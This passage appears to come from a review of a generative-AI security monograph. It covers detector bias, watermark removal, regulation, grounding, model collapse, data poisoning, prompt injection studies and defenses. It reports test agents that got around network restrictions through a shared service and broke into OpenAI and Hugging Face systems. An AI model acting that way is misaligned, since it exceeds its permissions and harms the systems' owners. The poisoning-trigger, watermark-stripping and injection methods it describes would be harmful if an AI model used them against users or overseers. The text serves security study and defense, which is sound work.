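False accusations also happen without any attacker. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of the essays as AI-made, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged used especially predictable wording, which many detectors treat as a sign of AI. The samples were small and the detectors date from 2023, but the results show that a low average error rate can hide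 a very high one for a particular group.

Watermarks largely avoid this bias because their detectors look for a planted pattern instead of analyzing style. The monograph lists this as an advantage, along with false positive rates that designers can calculate. But non-native writers may still be more likely to produce watermarked text. Anthropic notes that a translation by its model Claude carries a watermark, since Claude chooses every word. A reader can't tell from the watermark that the ideas and the original text were the writer's own.

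### Can any watermark resist removal?

Barrett and colleagues concluded that "no provably robust watermark exists", and the case for this grew stronger before the journal published their work. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman et al., November 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark from a text while keeping its quality about the same. The attacker needs a way to judge quality and a way to make small random changes that often preserve it. They repeat such changes, rejecting any that lower the quality, until the watermark is gone.

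The researchers used this method to remove three text watermarks with only a minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

Some designers describe their watermarks as provably robust, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* mentions one such watermark. This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a proof can cover limited changes to a text without covering every possible rewrite. The monograph's conclusion therefore still holds for attackers who can rewrite the whole text.

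### Watermarks in everyday use

Companies have introduced watermarks despite these limits. Since 2024, Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Google and OpenAI also use SynthID for images.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID for text, and has since extended it to many older models. When several words would fit, a model normally uses a random number to choose between them. This method uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead, whereas Kirchenbauer's scheme gives green words a fixed bonus. Google tested SynthID on some Gemini users and found no significant difference in how they rated the answers.

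Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes Claude's watermark, but light editing probably doesn't. Short passages and computer code may contain too little of the watermark to detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text without a mark was not necessarily written by a person. A detected mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, perhaps as an editor.

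Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot check for the mark. Anthropic's text detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Limiting access makes sense for security because, according to the monograph, watermarks resisted attacks only when attackers had no access to the detector. For example, Sadasivan and colleagues reduced detection from 99.8% to 4% by rewording each text several times and keeping the version with the lowest detector score.

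But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to verify a company's statements. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key. A published test found nothing in ten setups, although Anthropic said the model was watermarked. A redesigned test found a pattern that was absent from two Claude models not yet watermarked. However, the watermarked model refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some versions of the test more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the study's rules. The study did not measure how well the watermark survives rewording.

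### Where watermarks make sense, and what the law requires

Barrett and colleagues recommended watermarks where people have a reason not to remove them. This still looks like good advice. A developer can use watermarks to keep AI-made text out of future training data, and a business can use them to check which documents its own AI system produced. Watermarks are much less useful against propagandists or students who want to cheat.

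The monograph also suggested a trust badge for mobile apps that certify where their content came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard also known as C2PA, similarly attach a signed record of origin to a file. Some cameras support them, so a news agency can use them to show that a photograph is genuine, and the agency has no reason to remove the record. That would help with a case like the Pentagon picture, although taking a screenshot removes the record and many genuine photos never had one.

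The EU goes further than the monograph advises by requiring marks even when people have an incentive to remove them. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers must mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. This rule has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and older systems have until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Organizations that use AI to make deepfakes must also label them.

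Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code. The European Commission listed 266 signatories on November 18, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. The law requires marks to be robust and reliable only "as far as technically feasible", so it does not require an unremovable watermark, which researchers have been unable to build. The code also requires detection systems to be interoperable from February 2, 2027, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

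Marking rules work best if they cover every capable model. Sadasivan and colleagues warned that attackers would otherwise switch to one without a watermark. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish powerful open models, are not on the Commission's list. Both companies may still have to comply with the law in Europe, but people who run an open model on their own computers can often turn off its watermark.

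California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detection tool. It does not cover text. Legislators amended the act in 2025 and moved its starting date to August 2, 2026.

### The proposed repository

Barrett and colleagues complained that designers often tested their defenses against outdated attacks. They called for a shared repository of the latest attacks and defenses, and cited IBM's ART, a collection of tools for testing machine learning systems, as a successful example. The public service they recommended would have drawn on DARPA's Semantic Forensics program (SemaFor), which developed ways to detect manipulated media, trace its source, and judge whether someone had made or altered it for malicious purposes.

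DARPA took a step in this direction in March 2024 by announcing a public catalog of open-source tools from SemaFor and an open research challenge on detecting AI-made images. The catalog offers defenses, but it is not the regularly updated collection of attacks and defenses that the paper envisioned, and there is no clear sign that anyone has built one. The European Commission planned to start two task forces in September 2026 for signatories of its code to share good practices, which could serve part of the same purpose.

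## What weaknesses did it see in the models themselves, and what was to contain them?

Watermarks and detectors deal with content a model has already produced. Barrett and colleagues also described weaknesses in the models themselves. Developers have made progress on most of them since 2023 but have not eliminated any.

One weakness was poor social awareness. Snapchat's chatbot, for example, gave a 13-year-old unsuitable advice about dating a 30-year-old. The paper called for new tests that take social context into account.

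### Hallucination and grounding

A language model can write fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucination. Barrett and colleagues reprinted an example in which a model gave a nonexistent paper as the most cited work in economics. The paper's supposed authors, journal and title wording were all typical of famous economics papers. Models learn which words tend to appear together, so they can produce a likely combination that is false.

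In 2023, a New York lawyer who had mistaken ChatGPT for a search tool filed six precedents it had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

"Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI" proposed grounding as the remedy, which means making a model's statements attributable to a source. A statement is attributable if an ordinary reader would agree that it follows from the source. The right source depends on the application, so a system that answers health questions might rely on a chosen set of medical journals. Grounding doesn't guarantee truth, because the source may be wrong.

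Barrett and colleagues described several methods, which developers can combine:

- A second model can check whether the source entails each sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the source is. With a large collection of documents, software first has to find the relevant passage.
- Developers can put the relevant passages in the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. This is simple and requires no access to the model's inner workings.
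- Developers can tune the model by training it further on well-supported answers, or by rewarding answers that people or a checking model rate as supported.
- If a sentence fails the check, software can show the model the relevant passage and ask for a revision.

Suppose that a security analyst uploads a report saying that an employee opened an email attachment on March 3, and that the attachment installed a program that contacted an outside server and copied 40 employees' passwords. A model writes this summary:

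1. An employee opened an email attachment on March 3.
2. The attachment installed a program that contacted an outside server.
3. A foreign government was behind the attack.

The report supports the first two sentences but does not mention who was responsible. The checker rejects the third sentence, and the model deletes it.

Every remaining sentence is now supported, but the summary is still misleading because it leaves out the stolen passwords. An analyst who relied on it might not reset them. The entailment check cannot detect this omission because it only examines sentences in the summary. Barrett and colleagues warned of the same problem with drug side effects, where a grounded answer may omit some of the views in the sources. Software could also check whether the summary covers each point in the report, but a good summary leaves out most points, so somebody has to decide which ones matter.

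To measure grounding, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the 1,719 tasks in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request to answer from that document alone. Three language models judged the answers. The judges first rejected answers that did not properly address the request, so that a model could not score well by writing almost nothing, and then rejected those with unsupported claims. The best model, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%, so about one answer in six failed even though the model had the source. Much stronger models have appeared since.

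The other methods have drawbacks too. The monograph called designing prompts for grounding "still an art" and noted that tuned models often just copy their sources word for word. It also called for research into why models hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) partly blamed tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model optimized for such tests should always guess. If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

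### Model collapse

AI-written text is spreading on the internet, where developers collect much of their training data. Barrett and colleagues feared that new models would learn from the output of older ones and amplify their errors and biases. In the worst case this leads to model collapse, a decline in quality over successive generations of models.

Rare material is especially easy to lose. Suppose a model includes a certain fact in an average of one in 1,000 documents it writes, and a new model learns only from 1,000 of those documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, the new model cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model that learns only from its output.

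Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training successive models. In one, each model's output replaced the earlier data. In the other, the researchers added the output to the earlier data and kept the original human material. For linear regression, a simple statistical method, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

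1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times that of the first generation. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 20 generations, the error is 20 times as large with replacement, but at most 1.6 times as large with accumulation. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern.

The internet is more like the second case, since people add new pages without deleting most of the old ones. Collapse therefore looks avoidable if developers keep enough human data, although models could still lose some quality or variety. In their report on the 2024 panel, Christodorescu and colleagues still described model collapse as an open problem. Mitchell told the panel about Stanford research suggesting that collapse might begin once AI-made content passes some threshold. Models have improved greatly since then, so any such effect has not been strong enough to stop progress.

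### Data poisoning

Attackers can also plant harmful examples in training data, which is called data poisoning. Barrett and colleagues cited research showing that attackers could poison datasets collected from the web by changing only a small percentage of the examples. They added that different organizations often carry out different stages of training, which makes it harder to keep bad data out.

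Later research suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. (Carlini, who co-wrote the monograph, also co-wrote this paper.) They tried to give each model a hidden flaw that made it write nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Those documents were only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

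Larger datasets offered no protection against poisoning in this experiment, though they would offer some if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data. But writing nonsense is a fairly harmless flaw, and the result may not apply to more complex behavior or to much larger models. Attackers also have to get the poisoned documents into the training data.

Barrett and colleagues suggested that "truly open-source models", whose training data anyone can examine, might be a first step toward solving these problems. Openness would help researchers trace a flaw after discovering it, but finding a few hundred bad documents in advance is much harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review written by more than 100 experts, notes that filtering large training datasets is expensive and error-prone.

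### Unpredictability and prompt injection

Large language models can do many things that nobody specifically trained them to do. Barrett and colleagues saw this as a security problem, because developers cannot test for abilities they don't know about. Models can also be sensitive to wording. A model that correctly answers "What is 6+7?" may give an inconsistent answer when asked whether 6+7 is 13.

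Prompt injection exploits the way a model reads instructions and other material as one stream of text. If someone asks an assistant to summarize their inbox, the assistant may follow an instruction planted in one of the emails. Barrett and colleagues warned that such an attack could spread through all the parts of an agent and cause a chain of failures. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks.

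Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition that tested how well agents resist these attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as handling email or reviewing code. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

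Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. The participants knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker usually would, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, though they did not study attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

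### Three lines of defense

Barrett and colleagues recommended several safeguards because they did not expect any single one to be perfect. These were filters, training on human preferences, and red teaming, which means testing a system by simulating attacks on it.

A newly trained language model predicts likely text, which is not necessarily helpful or safe. Those qualities are hard to express as a formula, so developers have people compare or rate the model's answers and then train it to produce the kind those people prefer.

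This works well for ordinary use, but people's approval is an imperfect guide to good behavior. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without pointing out that it has the wrong number of syllables. They also cite evidence that chatbots are more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data.

Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. Developers can adapt them to each product without retraining the model. Bengio and colleagues consider them very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse. But filters need extra computing power, and determined attackers can get past some of them, for example by dividing a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

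Red teaming helps developers find the failures that remain, so they can train the model to resist similar attacks. Software now does much of this work. OpenAI built an attacking model called GPT-Red and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a recreation of the competition's test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people, according to IT Brief UK.

The training helped most against attacks like those GPT-Red had produced. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive through the chat. The average failure rate was 3.77% when the instructions were hidden in other content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

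Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times. This supports the monograph's advice to use a diverse red team.

Low failure rates can also give a false sense of security, because attackers can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with especially strong attacks. The last column shows what would happen if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success.

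| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts helped attackers less than independent attempts would have, probably because the model resists some attacks almost every time. But an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

The setting matters just as much. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. The safeguards lowered the success rate, but it remained too high for an agent with access to a bank account.

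Newer models are more resistant to prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan test of these attacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is "significantly more robust" to them than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### Limits outside the model

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues argue that the system around an agent must enforce security, in addition to whatever protection the model provides. For example, an assistant that only summarizes email does not need permission to send it. If the software withholds that permission, a planted instruction to forward a confidential file fails even when the model tries to obey it.

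Mitchell had made a similar argument at the 2024 panel, recommending that developers build LLMs into larger systems that offer better guarantees. Mitchell also thought prompt injection was solvable because network engineers had found workable strategies for a comparable problem, though a solution might not come soon.

Strict limits make agents less useful. An assistant that is not allowed to send email, for example, can't reply to messages. Asking the user to approve each action is a compromise, but people tend to trust automated systems too much and may approve requests without reading them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges such trade-offs in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It considers security a shared responsibility of the companies that develop models, the organizations that deploy them and the people who use them.

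The system around a model can fail too. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents used a shared software service to get around network restrictions. The restrictions covered direct connections but not what the service could do on the agents' behalf. The agents then broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' own safeguards for the tests.

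### Liability, identity and values

Barrett and colleagues did not think technical measures would be enough. They also wanted developers and providers to be legally liable, which would give companies a financial reason to test their products carefully. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse or negligence. They left open how to divide liability among the parties.

No US federal law settles this. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer.

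The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software as a product and so lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Barrett and colleagues also suggested that people could build up a public online identity with verifiable credentials, so that readers could trace information to its source. Parts of this now exist. Content Credentials record where a file came from, and EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, but neither is the reputation system the paper proposed. People can make false statements under a verified name, and some, such as whistleblowers, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

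The proposal on values is the least settled. Developers want models to follow human values, but people disagree about what those are. Bengio and colleagues describe three approaches: a model can decline to answer controversial questions, take a middle position, or adapt to each user. Refusals are unhelpful, a middle position neglects minorities, and a model that adapts to its users may reinforce their prejudices. Some critics also say these techniques distract from the question of who holds power over AI. Barrett and colleagues recommended broad public discussion, which is sensible but does not tell a developer what to do when people still disagree.

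### Research access and partnerships

Barrett and colleagues worried that only a few rich companies could afford to train the largest models, and that these companies might put profit ahead of safety research. They proposed cheaper training methods, government support and access to open models. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and other AI resources. Open models have also become much better, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best ones were less than a year behind the best closed models.

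Open models help attackers as well, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards through further training, and its developer cannot recall the copies. It is also unclear who should be accountable if somebody modifies an open model and causes harm.

Attackers can use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones. Barrett and colleagues cited a 2023 study in which attacks developed on open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. With this risk in mind, Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen, Alibaba's open model, but failed against the closed models. Outside researchers can study these, but they have to request an evaluation to use the more dangerous attacks.

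Removing dangerous material from the data before training may be a partial solution, because a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective as safeguards added later at preventing harmful retraining, though it may also remove useful knowledge.

The monograph's call for partnerships among government, universities and industry has probably led to the most practical work. One example is the prompt injection competition, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped design with the UK's AI Security Institute. Each company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received the complete data.
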